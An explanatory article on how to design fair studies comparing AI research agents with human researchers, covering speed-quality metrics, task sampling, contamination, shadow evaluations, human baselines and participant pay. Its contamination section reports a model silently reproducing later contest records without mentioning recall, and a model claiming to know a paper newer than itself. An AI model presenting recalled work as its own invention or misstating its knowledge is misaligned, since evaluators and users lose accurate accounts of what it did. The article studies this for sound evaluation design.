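# Comparing AI research agents with human researchers on speed and quality: how to design a fair study

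## What a head-to-head study compares

A head-to-head study gives an AI agent and human researchers the same piece of research, then compares how long each took and how good the results were. The studies that appeared in 2026 do not agree. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the best model on average outdid the best expert attempt at designing machine-learning experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents' best methods for correcting faults in small language models beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), experts graded two papers written by agents and rejected both outright.

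The agents that beat the 28 researchers and the agents whose papers failed ran on the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, so a better model doesn't explain the different results. The difference may come from one or more of the task, the software around the model, the conditions under which the people worked, and the standard the graders applied, all of which the study's designer chooses.

### Agents, researchers and two claims in one

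In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) use "agent" to mean a language model with access to tools, running in a loop. The model reads the task and writes a command, such as one to run a statistical script. The surrounding software, called the scaffold, executes the command and returns the output, which the model reads before writing the next command. The loop ends when the model submits its work or reaches its budget, which is the limit on time, computing or money. One complete attempt is called a run. A research agent is an agent that does research, which may mean rerunning the code behind a published paper, improving a training method, or taking an open question through to a manuscript.

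A study therefore tests a model together with its scaffold. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 39 tasks that involved reproducing published results from the original code and data. The model solved 94.9% of them with one scaffold and 51.3% with another, so a study that used only the second would have reported mediocre performance.

The agent is compared with the researcher, a human participant whose result (measured or estimated) is the human baseline. Speed and quality trade off, which complicates the finding everyone would like to report, that the agent is faster than the researcher and just as good. A person can hand in a rough analysis on Tuesday or a careful one on Friday, and an agent that stops early also leaves improvements unmade. Suppose an agent finishes in 3 hours and graders give its report 55 out of 100, while a researcher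 takes 20 hours and gets 70. These numbers don't show which would have scored higher if the agent had used the other 17 hours, or if the researcher had stopped at hour 3.

### Quality within a budget, and the cost of a given quality

A fair comparison fixes either the score or the resources used, and measures the other. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, formalised this in a July note on metrics of model ability. Let A(x) be the agent's score after using x hours, dollars or tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and H(x) the human's.

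The first basic quantity is expected quality within a given budget x, which is A(x) for the agent and H(x) for the human. The second is the time or cost needed to reach a given quality score q, which is the smallest x at which A(x) or H(x) reaches q. Dividing the human's smallest x by the agent's gives a ratio that METR calls human-relative cost. A ratio of 4 means the human needs four times as much time or money as the agent.

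An invented example shows how much hangs on the choice. The scores are averages over many attempts, out of 100.

| Budget (hours) | Agent's expected quality | Researcher's expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 5 |
| 2 | 50 | 15 |
| 4 | 56 | 30 |
| 8 | 60 | 50 |
| 16 | 62 | 62 |
| 32 | 63 | 80 |

If a study fixes the quality at 50, the agent is four times as fast, taking 2 hours to the researcher's 8. If it fixes the budget at 32 hours, the researcher wins by 80 to 63. Both results are true, but neither kind of comparison always favors the same side. At a budget of 8 hours, the agent leads by 60 to 50. At a quality of 80, there is no speed ratio to report because the agent doesn't reach that quality within the times shown in the table.

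Current agents show the pattern in the table, according to a companion note by METR (2026): they are ahead of people at low budgets and behind them at high ones. The note calls the budget at which the curves cross the agent's "expenditure horizon", which is 16 hours in the table. METR also estimated horizons for real agents, using a public contest to train a small language model in as little time as possible. Each 1% of improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour, and the agents' horizons were between $0 and $3,000. A crossing exists only while agents run out of improvements sooner than people do. Once an agent leads at every budget, the horizon is undefined, though human-relative cost can still be used.

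Computing efficiency and final scores can also improve at different rates. In *TasteVal*, models' computing efficiency relative to experts doubled about every 3 months after December 2025, while their final scores relative to experts doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period from 2023.

The comparison also depends on whether the budget is measured in hours or dollars. Chen and colleagues paid their researchers $150 an hour and estimated that running one agent cost roughly $4 an hour, excluding the hardware for its experiments. At those rates, the agent's full 32 hours in the table cost $128, less than one hour of a researcher's time. If the agent gained nothing after hour 32, the crossing point would move from 16 hours each to a little over $2,400 each.

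"Expected" in the first quantity means the average over attempts, not the result of the best attempt. The winning agent method in Chen and colleagues' study was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which they say biases the figure upwards. For example, if 150 methods all had a true score of 50, and measurement error had a standard deviation of 5 points, the luckiest would score about 63.

### Four designs and the question each answers

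The most direct design is to give an agent and human researchers the same task. It shows who does the task better or finishes it sooner under these conditions, and it is the only one of the four designs that can measure both speed and quality for both sides. It is also expensive, because it requires paying skilled people for hours or days of work that an agent may duplicate.

Comparing the agent with published results takes less work because the human results already exist. This design tests whether an agent can match what a field has achieved on a problem. Results vary a lot. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that agents matched published results on only a minority of the tasks in NatureBench, a set drawn from papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They also report that ScientistTwo, a research pipeline from Google, improved on the published method in 86 of 107 problems taken from conference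 papers. *ScientistTwo* (2026) rates the system's manuscripts as good enough for top AI conferences, but below the level that earns a spotlight.

ScientistTwo did its coding and experiments with Claude Opus 4.8, the same model whose papers the experts in Kirgis and colleagues' study rejected. Gusev and Bernal Neira rightly say that the two results are not a controlled comparison, because ScientistTwo's problems came with programs that score a result automatically and the other agents' questions did not. Comparing an agent's work with published papers can also support a claim about quality, but hardly one about speed. A paper seldom records how many hours went into it, and its researchers had to find the problem before solving it, while the agent starts from a problem that somebody has already shown to be solvable.

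The third design compares researchers working with AI help and without it. The difference, known as uplift, shows how access to an agent changes people's performance. Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomised experiment of this kind on 20 machine-learning and social-science papers and found that working with an agent more than halved the time needed to reproduce results. Brodeur, Valenta, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, found no such benefit with ChatGPT as it was in 2024. Neither finding shows how well an agent would do alone, because a person and an agent together may do better than either would alone, and METR points to evidence that people with AI help sometimes do worse than people without it.

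Finally, a developer can test whether an agent can write a paper that meets the standard for human work by submitting its papers to blind peer review, where reviewers do not know which submissions came from a machine. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe submitting three manuscripts by their system, The AI Scientist, to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. One received an average score of 6.33, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference.

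Yamada and colleagues suggest that peer review is perhaps the fairest test, and they have a point in one respect, since every paper faces the same reviewers under the same rules. But Kirgis and colleagues give good reasons to expect little from it. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Papers by agents are also cheap to produce. If each had a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted ten would have an 89% chance of getting at least one accepted, and could announce the successes without reporting the rejections.

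That last complaint does not apply to Yamada and colleagues' submissions, since they reported all three and used no other venue. But they did pick the most promising outputs by hand at each stage before submitting. They argue that the system would have produced the same papers without this selection, but alongside others and at a higher total cost. That is a fair reply if the question is whether the system can ever produce an acceptable paper, but it leaves the expected quality of a run unknown.

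### Two kinds of validity, and two meanings of "fair"

A study has internal validity if the difference it measures is due to who did the work. Uplift experiments usually protect this through random assignment. Brodeur and colleagues randomly chose which teams could use ChatGPT, so stronger researchers couldn't sort themselves into one group. Researchers comparing agents with people can't randomly assign participants to be human or AI, so they have to remove the other differences one by one. Any that remain could also explain the result.

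In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the researchers and the agents worked under different conditions. Each researcher had up to eight hours to propose a method and never saw it run. The agents worked five at a time for up to 48 hours, saw their scores, and revised. They overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, which is about 32 agent-hours if all five were busy throughout. The data cannot show whether the agents had better ideas or whether anyone who could test and revise would have beaten people who could not. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

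External validity is whether a result holds for real research. METR thinks it plausible that agents do well on textbook problems but still fail to improve methods that experts have refined for years. Kirgis and colleagues object that choosing hypotheses and abandoning dead ends cannot be reduced to raising a score. Their own study covers only two papers, so its external validity is also limited. Nadgir and colleagues tested part of this concern directly by trying agents on 19 further reproduction tasks, mostly from fields outside the original set, such as physics and engineering. The top five agents still solved between 89.5% and 100% of them. That is reassuring about new fields, but the tasks did not test new kinds of work.

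Results also go out of date. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a limitation found in one model is evidence about that model on that date. Brodeur and colleagues published their trial in 2026 but tested models from 2024, so its poor figures for AI-led work should not be taken to describe current agents.

The two kinds of validity can conflict, which causes much of the disagreement about fairness. Fair can mean equal conditions, where both sides get the same materials, tools, time and number of tries, or normal conditions, where each side works as it would outside a study. An eight-hour limit gives both sides the same time, but a researcher whose projects last months would have to work in an unfamiliar way. Limiting both sides to one attempt is also equal, but almost anyone who had an agent would run it more than once.

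*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other AI agents to a simulated business user's requirements, mixes the two. Two people attempted each task under conditions matched to the agent's "as closely as practicable", with a soft limit of four hours. They could use a coding assistant running on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model behind the agent's attempts. This is a reasonable choice because many people now work this way, but it means the study compares a model working alone with a person directing the same model. Neither side was consistently ahead, but this result is almost no evidence of how an unaided person would have done.

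A study testing whether an agent is the more capable researcher should give both sides equal conditions, because a gap in results could otherwise come from unequal time or tries. Normal conditions are more useful to a laboratory deciding who should take on its next project, provided that the study counts what each side spent. In Chen and colleagues' study, running five agents for 48 hours at $4 an hour cost $960 per fault, excluding hardware. The human ideas cost up to about $5,000 per fault, for about four ideas at up to $1,200 each. The agents may well have been cheaper, despite working far more hours. Even equal spending would not have settled who had the better ideas, because the researchers had no chance to revise theirs.

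## Choosing research tasks that are fair to both sides

A comparison can be unfair even with equal hours and tools if the tasks suit one side. OpenAI estimates that its coding agents succeed at 79% of jobs that involve monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs that involve writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Suppose human researchers succeed at 60% of both. A study with eight monitoring jobs and two serving jobs would put the agents ahead by 68% to 60%, while reversing the mix would put them behind by 36% to 60%.

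The choice of task can matter more than the choice of model. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which seven models read the main finding of each of four AI safety papers and proposed follow-up experiments. With 64 proposals per paper, the models together recovered all eight claims hidden from them in one paper but only two of seven in another. Scores varied about 1.4 times as much across papers as across models. The ratio is rough because it comes from only four papers, but swapping one paper for another could easily have changed the result.

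### Contamination

METR ran into contamination in its own work on the model-training contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants publish the code behind each record, so anyone who starts from an old record can improve on it by copying newer ones. METR first started agents from a record set in November 2024. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and did so. GPT-5.5 never mentioned remembering anything, but some of its changes closely resembled those in later records. METR dropped these runs from its main evidence because counting them would have credited the agents with inventing changes they may have recalled.

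GPT-5.5's silence shows why a study can't rely on agents to report what they remember. Asking them directly doesn't work well either. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* first asked each model whether it recognised the papers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed to know one that appeared after its own release. The post then asked models to name a paper's authors from its title, but a model that guesses "Li" or "Wang" will often be right by luck. A commenter proposed a better test, which gives the model the title and authors, asks for as many details of the paper as possible, and compares the answer with the guesses of a model whose training ended before the paper came out. Those guesses show how much a model can get right without having seen the paper. Even this test can miss knowledge that surfaces only when the agent starts work, so it is better at detecting contamination than at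 ruling it out.

Keeping some questions private is another safeguard. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) introduced FrontierScience, a set of more than 700 science questions. The company published 160 and held back the rest to track contamination. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on equally hard private ones, it has probably been exposed to the public ones. Study designers need to check human participants for prior exposure too, because a specialist may have read the relevant paper or heard a talk about it.

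### Targets, feedback and length

A numerical target with quick feedback lets an agent compensate for weaker judgment by making more attempts. Suppose both sides have eight hours and can run one experiment at a time. A researcher needs 20 minutes to think of each change and code it, and an agent needs one minute. If an experiment takes two minutes, the researcher can test 21 changes and the agent 160. If an experiment takes three hours, each can test only two.

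Agents do work this way when they can. In METR's speedrun experiments, GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, mostly by recombining a few settings. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", though he judged about 70% of the ideas from the two best models good enough to adopt. This is useful research, but a study made up entirely of such tasks would provide little evidence of whether agents can decide what to investigate.

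Open questions test whether an agent can work out which experiment would answer them, without a single score to improve. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 15 follow-up projects proposed by working scientists. Some had a number to improve, such as the speed with which a method reconstructs a function. About half were exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. A designer can also hide the scoring metric of an existing task, as Jaffe and Sherburn did in a version of *TasteVal*.

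Short tasks tend to favor agents as well. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but 35% of those that would take four to eight. An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A study of two-hour tasks is much cheaper to staff, but its result shouldn't be applied to projects that last a week.

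### Selecting on the agent's own results

Designers sometimes choose tasks by checking how models do on them. When OpenAI built FrontierScience, its question writers discarded some tasks that the company's own models had answered correctly. This keeps the test hard enough to track progress, but OpenAI warns that it probably biases the test against its models compared with others. The same filtering would seriously bias a comparison with people. Suppose agents and researchers each solve 60 of 100 candidate tasks, with 40 of those in common. Throwing out everything the agents solved leaves 40 tasks, of which the researchers solve 20 and the agents none, even though both sides did equally well on the full set.

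Choosing tasks because agents are known to do well on them biases the study in the agents' favor. This bias is harder to spot than one created by discarding tasks, because nothing has to be removed. A company that builds its study around coding problems with automatic tests has already done most of this selection by choosing that type of problem.

### What METR looks for in an optimization problem

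A study can still include optimization problems, in which the aim is to improve a number under fixed rules. METR lists eight criteria for choosing such problems and judges that the speedrun meets most of them.

| Criterion | How the NanoGPT speedrun measures up |
|---|---|
| The problem resembles frontier AI research | A training method devised for the speedrun, Muon, has spread widely, but the contest's model is far smaller than commercial ones |
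| The outcome has a clear definition | Time taken to reach a fixed prediction error on fixed hardware |
| Progress is regular | Since early 2025, no single contribution has cut training time by more than 8% |
| Data exist on the return to human effort | Two leading contributors estimated the hours behind six of their records |
| Progress is cheap to verify | Training takes under two minutes, though noise means averaging many runs |
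| Agents have not already done much of the optimizing | At least one record before METR's starting point came from an AI |
| The agent does not know later solutions | No model METR asked showed knowledge of later records |
| The developer has not trained the agent on the problem | Unknown, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed it |

Two of these criteria conflict. If the starting point is too recent, earlier agents may have already found the improvements that the new agent would find, which makes the new agent look worse than it is. If the starting point is too old, the new agent's training data may include later solutions, which makes it look better. METR chose a record from March 2026 as its starting point. Claude Opus 4.8's training data ran to May 2026 and could have included later records, so METR had to question the model about them.

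Giving human participants the same starting point doesn't fully remove the problem. Previous agents will have used up the kinds of ideas agents have, while a person may still think of something else. The range of usable starting points is also likely to shrink as training data becomes more recent and AI contributes more of the records.

METR warns that the task criteria, apart from resemblance to frontier research, are meant to make measurement practical and may overstate how useful agents are by simplifying the problem. A single clear number, steady progress and easy checks all help an agent, so the problems that are easiest to measure well are a poor sample of research as a whole.

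### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues use what they call a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a research paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade its output as they would a conference submission. The agent can't have memorised the findings and can't look them up, and the graders have spent months on the question.

The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper asked whether a language model's stable patterns of behavior can be broken down into traits and controlled by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The TabPFN paper asked for an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes materially less accurate on new data. The alarm had to work without the right answers.

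The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, with $3,000 of model credit, further credit for specialised processors, a virtual machine and access to the open web. It had six days, including a 24-hour extension that the team granted after seeing the first drafts. The team also repaired a software fault and asked for a more readable rewrite, but left all the research decisions to the agents.

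The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed faults on rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. This success surprised the study's collaborators, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. The graders also found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the finished papers received low scores.

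| Scale | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The team identified five failure modes from the agents' logs. The agents had poor judgment about what makes research publishable. They tested ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic data and presented weak negative results as findings. For example, the TabPFN agent tried several signals inside the model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal could. Its grader, Viet Nguyen, called this "proof by example".

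The agents also responded uncreatively to problems with their research designs. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later raised, and the agents replied by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also did not backtrack effectively. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never went back to exploring, though it had more than 100 hours left.

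The other two failures were that the agents underused their resources and drifted from explicit instructions as the days went on. Both agents spent less than half of their model credit, and the Personas agent settled on a method after five hours of exploration, though it had planned 42. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have been enough to get them rejected without review.

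The team then repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, using up the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It did find a real-world dataset with the right kind of change, which was better than the synthetic data the first agent had mostly used. Otherwise its failures were much the same, including experiments too small to support a conclusion and no new contribution. That makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused these failures, although the team spent less effort tuning Codex.

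### What unpublished questions solve and what they cost

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, that the graders had their own answers to the questions and knew that an AI wrote the papers, that the team used its discretion in choosing the papers, and that a better model or scaffold might have done better. They told the agents about the evaluation and its rubric, which could have changed how the agents behaved. They also disagree among themselves about whether the failures show a lack of creativity, poor judgment or something else. Members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, and they say this could have affected the design and the interpretation.

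The small sample is the biggest of these problems. Before the study, the median collaborator gave the agents a 30% chance of a weak accept or better. If that had been the true rate, there would still have been a 49% chance of two rejections out of two. The low scores and repeated failures add information beyond the two verdicts, but they aren't enough to estimate how often agents would fail on other questions.

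The graders also had a stake in their own approach. David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, noted in an aside that it "basically misses the point of our paper", which the agent had never seen. He said he would leave that remark out of a review, and his formal criticisms don't depend on it. The TabPFN agent concluded from a few failed signals that all possible signals would fail, an error any competent reader could check. So the graders' stake probably didn't cause good papers to be rejected here, but it could easily decide the outcome for a paper near the acceptance threshold.

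A question taken from a finished paper has another flaw, which is that its wording tends to reflect that somebody has already answered it. The TabPFN question required the agent to design a detector and explain why it works for this type of model in particular, which left little room to report that an approach had failed. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their design required a paper and gave the agent no option to abstain. In a fair version, the study designers would state in advance how graders will treat a sound negative result.

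The largest gap for a head-to-head study is that nobody else attempted the questions in six days. The original authors had months and far more computing power, so their papers show that the questions had worthwhile answers, but not what a researcher would have produced under the agent's limits. The authors can't provide this comparison because they already know the answers, so a study has to recruit other specialists before the work becomes public. The Personas paper has since been published, so its question is no longer safe to use with newer models.

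### Can graders score an open question reliably?

Adding open questions only adds noise if graders can't agree on what counts as good research, and the disagreement between the two NeurIPS committees shows that this worry is reasonable. But much of that disagreement comes from asking reviewers for a general verdict, and study designers can ask graders something narrower.

Lee and colleagues settled the conditions for success in advance. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, each proposed at least one unpublished follow-up to their own work and stated what a successful paper would have to show. A model turned these conditions into draft rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits. The agents saw every condition but could choose their own methods. The grader, also a model, answered specific questions about whether the work was honest, complete and good enough to meet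 the scientist's conditions, such as whether the numbers in the paper matched the logs.

None of the 135 submissions from nine agents passed every check. Of these, 114 failed the integrity check, most often because the paper didn't match its own code. The grader could check for such failures objectively even though the research questions had no known answers.

The overall pass rate of zero is less informative than it looks, because passing required meeting every condition on a long checklist. Even a researcher with a 95% chance of meeting each of 40 independent conditions would meet them all only 13% of the time. The best agent, GPT-6-Astra, met about 84% of the conditions on its research and deliverables, and 98% of those on integrity. Across all agents, 128 submissions had inadequate files or records, while 83 missed the scientific targets. No human scientist attempted these projects under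 the same rubric, so nobody knows whether a good one would have passed.

A study can score open questions reliably if it sets the scoring conditions before anyone attempts the tasks, reports partial scores alongside the pass rate, and has people attempt the same tasks as the agents. The checklist will still miss some of what makes research valuable, but leaving open questions out would be worse, because the study would then have no evidence about the work on which agents and researchers seem to differ most.

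### A procedure for drawing the tasks

The first step is to define the population of research work that the result should describe. "Computational projects of one to five days begun by doctoral students in machine learning at three universities this year" is specific enough to sample from, while "AI research" is too vague. Designers have often skipped this step. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* observed that early evaluations were developed piecemeal from tasks that seemed intuitively relevant.

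Listing the work that researchers do shows which parts of it a study's tasks leave out. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research into more than 60 tasks across six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The list is meant to help avoid "streetlighting", or drawing conclusions from whatever is easiest to measure. Other fields would need their own lists, perhaps built from project records or interviews.

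Logs of what people already give to agents are a biased source of tasks for the study. When OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of agents by Epoch AI's categories, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. Researchers presumably hand over the work they expect agents to do well. OpenAI's success rates also leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removes many of the open-ended ones.

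The designer should next sample tasks at random within each category, in proportion to the hours that researchers spend on it. If they spend 20% of their time planning, 50% building and 30% analysing, a study with 20 tasks would draw four, ten and six. The designer should check that the sample includes long and short tasks, and tasks with slow and fast feedback. Some of the tasks drawn will prove impractical, and the study should report how many it dropped and why. Lee and colleagues chose papers whose authors they could recruit and whose experiments needed only a computer. Those restrictions are sensible, but they mean the study provides no evidence about laboratory work.

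People outside the study should then pilot each task from start to finish. They can find missing files, contradictory instructions and unrealistic time limits, and show whether good work scores well on the rubric. The wording also needs testing, because *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) found that the one or two sentences setting the research area changed what kind of research an agent produced. The designer should drop a task only for a defect, not because pilot participants did badly on it, since that would favor the human researchers. Pilot participants can't take part in the study later because they have seen the tasks.

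The designer should fix the task list, wording and rubrics before any agent attempts a task, and deposit a dated copy where others can check it. That copy should include the rules for disqualifying a task based on memory-test results and for drawing its replacement. Any tuning of the scaffold should use separate practice tasks. Kirgis and colleagues ran their pilots on the same two papers as the main study and revised the scaffold after the pilots. They made only changes that would help with machine-learning research in general, and the agents failed anyway, so this did little harm. If the agents had succeeded, it would have been hard to tell how much the practice had helped.

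## Choosing and preparing the human researchers

Human performance on a research task depends on which humans attempt it. An agent can easily be faster than one researcher and slower than another, whether they are a doctoral student, a contractor hired for the week, a specialist in the exact topic or the person who runs the project. Published comparisons often handle this badly. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines using a checklist based on research on measurement and AI evaluation. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models robustly, and they recommended ways to design, carry out and report baselines. Claims of "super-human" performance may still be true, but readers may be unable to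 tell which humans the model outperformed.

### Outside contractors and a project's own maintainers

How long a task takes can depend heavily on who does it. In METR's study *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) recorded how long the maintainers of one of METR's own code repositories took to resolve real issues (faults and requested changes), then had outside contractors do the same work. They reported that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, a range based on four issues.

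| Issue | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Ratio | Contractor's score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 81 | 16.2 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 20 | 113 | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| 9-2 | 5 | 69 | 13.8 | 1.0, on a slight variant |
| 11 | 5 | 93 | 18.6 | 0.75 |

The contractor's work on issue 8 scored 0.25, which meant it still needed changes before the maintainers could use it. The contractor therefore hadn't finished after 113 minutes, and the true ratio for that issue is higher. The other ratios are sensitive to rounding. If the maintainer's five minutes on issue 1 were really four, the ratio would be 20, and if they were seven, it would be 12. Across the four issues, contractor time totals 356 minutes and maintainer time 35, a ratio of about ten. It would be unwise to apply that ratio to other projects, but measurement error is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

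Suppose an agent resolves issue 1 in 15 minutes, to the same standard. It is more than five times as fast as the contractor but takes three times as long as the maintainer. A study that recruited only contractors would report a large speed advantage for the agent, but using it would slow down the people who actually do this work.

Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the gap to context, meaning information that experienced employees use but that the task description omits and most outside experts don't know. For example, a maintainer may remember a similar fault from last year. But the contractors also lacked some general knowledge, asking questions such as "what is bootstrapping again?" (bootstrapping is a common statistical method). An outside specialist who knew the methods might therefore have performed somewhere between the two groups.

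The agents in this experiment, which ran on models from 2024, knew the tools but struggled with the larger codebase. Their success rates were roughly what the contractors' times would predict, and lower than the maintainers' times would predict. Issue 11 required only simple comments in ten files, but no agent completed it in 30 runs.

The gap probably narrows on longer tasks, because some of the time needed to learn a project is the same however long the task is. An extra hour of reading turns a five-minute job into a 65-minute one, but lengthens an eight-hour job by only an eighth. Kwa and colleagues found some support for this when they timed contractors on issues from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of coding problems. Its annotators had estimated how long each issue would take an engineer with a few hours' familiarity with the code. Four issues rated at under 15 minutes took contractors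 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two issues rated at one to four hours each took between two and three hours, within the estimate.

The choice of people also affects METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's horizon, METR models the chance of success as σ(β(log h − log t)). β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability and equals 0.5 at zero. For a given β, the chance of success depends only on the ratio of h to t, so dividing every human time by ten also divides the horizon by ten. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 110 minutes, would have a horizon of about 11 minutes if measured against people who worked ten times as fast.

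The real correction would be smaller, because METR designed its tasks to need little context. A constant correction factor would also leave the rate of progress unchanged. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique, reanalyses METR's data, which now cover 228 tasks. It finds that human time is a good overall guide to how hard a task is for AI, although the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. Contractors' times can therefore be good enough for tracking models from year to year but still be the wrong figures for claiming that agents work faster than a project's own staff.

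### Recruitment and screening

The designer should recruit from the population named in the study's claim. If the claim is about doctoral students in machine learning, the study needs a sample of those students, not a few picked because their supervisor favors them. Students are often the easiest people to recruit, and the designer can use them as long as nobody then describes the result as a win over "experts".

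Credentials alone are a weak way to screen researchers. METR's contractors averaged about five years of relevant experience, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, yet only 286 of their 558 attempts at METR's longer tasks succeeded. Kwa and colleagues tried to match people to tasks but expected imperfect matches, and they list insufficient expertise as one cause of failure.

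*SciPredict* (2026) tests whether models can predict the results of experiments in biology, chemistry and physics. It formally matched questions to its human participants' specialties, so that a low score would not simply reflect a biologist struggling with physics. About three quarters of the participants held doctorates, but for this purpose the matching matters more than the degrees, because a doctorate is little help with questions far outside its field.

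A short paid screening task is a better test of ability than a CV. It should resemble the study's tasks without being one of them, and the designer should set the pass mark before seeing any results. Excluding people after the main study is much riskier because it can reverse the result. Suppose five researchers score 30, 40, 60, 70 and 80. Their average is 56, so an agent that scores 65 beats them. If the designer then decides that the two lowest scorers "weren't really experts" and excludes them, the average rises to 70 and the agent loses.

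Nobody should attempt a task that they helped to write. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional work whose experts include former consultants, bankers and corporate lawyers, followed this rule when it tested 96 of its tasks on people. The experts who attempted each task had neither created nor reviewed it. They also found minor problems that the task writers had missed in 10% of the tasks.

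Reporting how the human researchers were chosen and prepared takes a paragraph or two. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how they performed and what resources they could use, or to explain why there was no human baseline. A study comparing AI agents with human researchers should also report how well participants already knew the topic and how many people declined, started and finished.

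### Pay, motivation and dropout

Pay influences how hard participants try when they spend a day on a difficult problem, and when they stop. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed how studies of people making decisions with AI pay their participants. It found bonuses in 52 of 97 papers and sorted them into rewards for completing something, for luck and for performance. Performance bonuses, which get the most attention, can backfire.

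METR paid its contractors bonuses for completing a task successfully and for doing so faster than other contractors. Kwa and colleagues found that this scheme also gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up, so that they could move on to a task where they expected to earn more. For example, a contractor with a 30% chance of earning a $600 bonus by working another six hours can expect an average of $30 an hour. If the next task offers an 80% chance of $300 for two hours' work, she can expect $120 an hour, so she should quit the first task even though she might have solved it. Other contractors gave up for unclear reasons, possibly boredom or interruptions.

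This makes human failures difficult to interpret. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon of about 1.5 hours for the contractors, even though the contractors could be paid for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low, and they are surely right, since it partly reflects the effect of the bonus scheme. Taken at face value, it would mean that o3 had already overtaken the professionals.

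Dropout distorts times as well as success rates. Suppose two of five researchers finish a task in 2 hours each, and the other three quit but would have needed 10 hours each. The average among finishers is 2 hours, but it would have been 6.8 hours if everyone had finished. An agent that takes 3 hours looks slower than the researchers by the first average and more than twice as fast by the second. METR timed only successful attempts on most of its tasks and acknowledges that this makes tasks look shorter, and models less capable, than they are. Excluding people who got bored is defensible, but it would be better to pay people in a way that keeps them working and to report what happened to everyone who started.

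How to pay participants depends on what the study measures. To compare the quality of work done in a fixed time, the designer can pay for the full period and add a bonus for graded quality, so nobody gains by stopping early. METR's eight-hour machine-learning tasks came close to this by asking people to get the best score they could in the time. To compare the time needed to reach a fixed standard, an hourly wage up to the time limit is safer than a flat fee, which rewards giving up. Because an hourly wage alone rewards slow work, the designer can add a bonus for reaching the standard and a smaller one for speed.

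Studies that need each person for several tasks can also pay a bonus for staying. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) paid participants £150 per task, plus £125 each for completing the fifth and eighth. Someone who completed eight tasks would therefore receive £1,450, including £275 for the fifth. These participants ranked agents' attempts at research rather than doing research themselves, but the scheme would work for either job. Because the bonus depends only on completing tasks, the study would still need a separate reward for quality.

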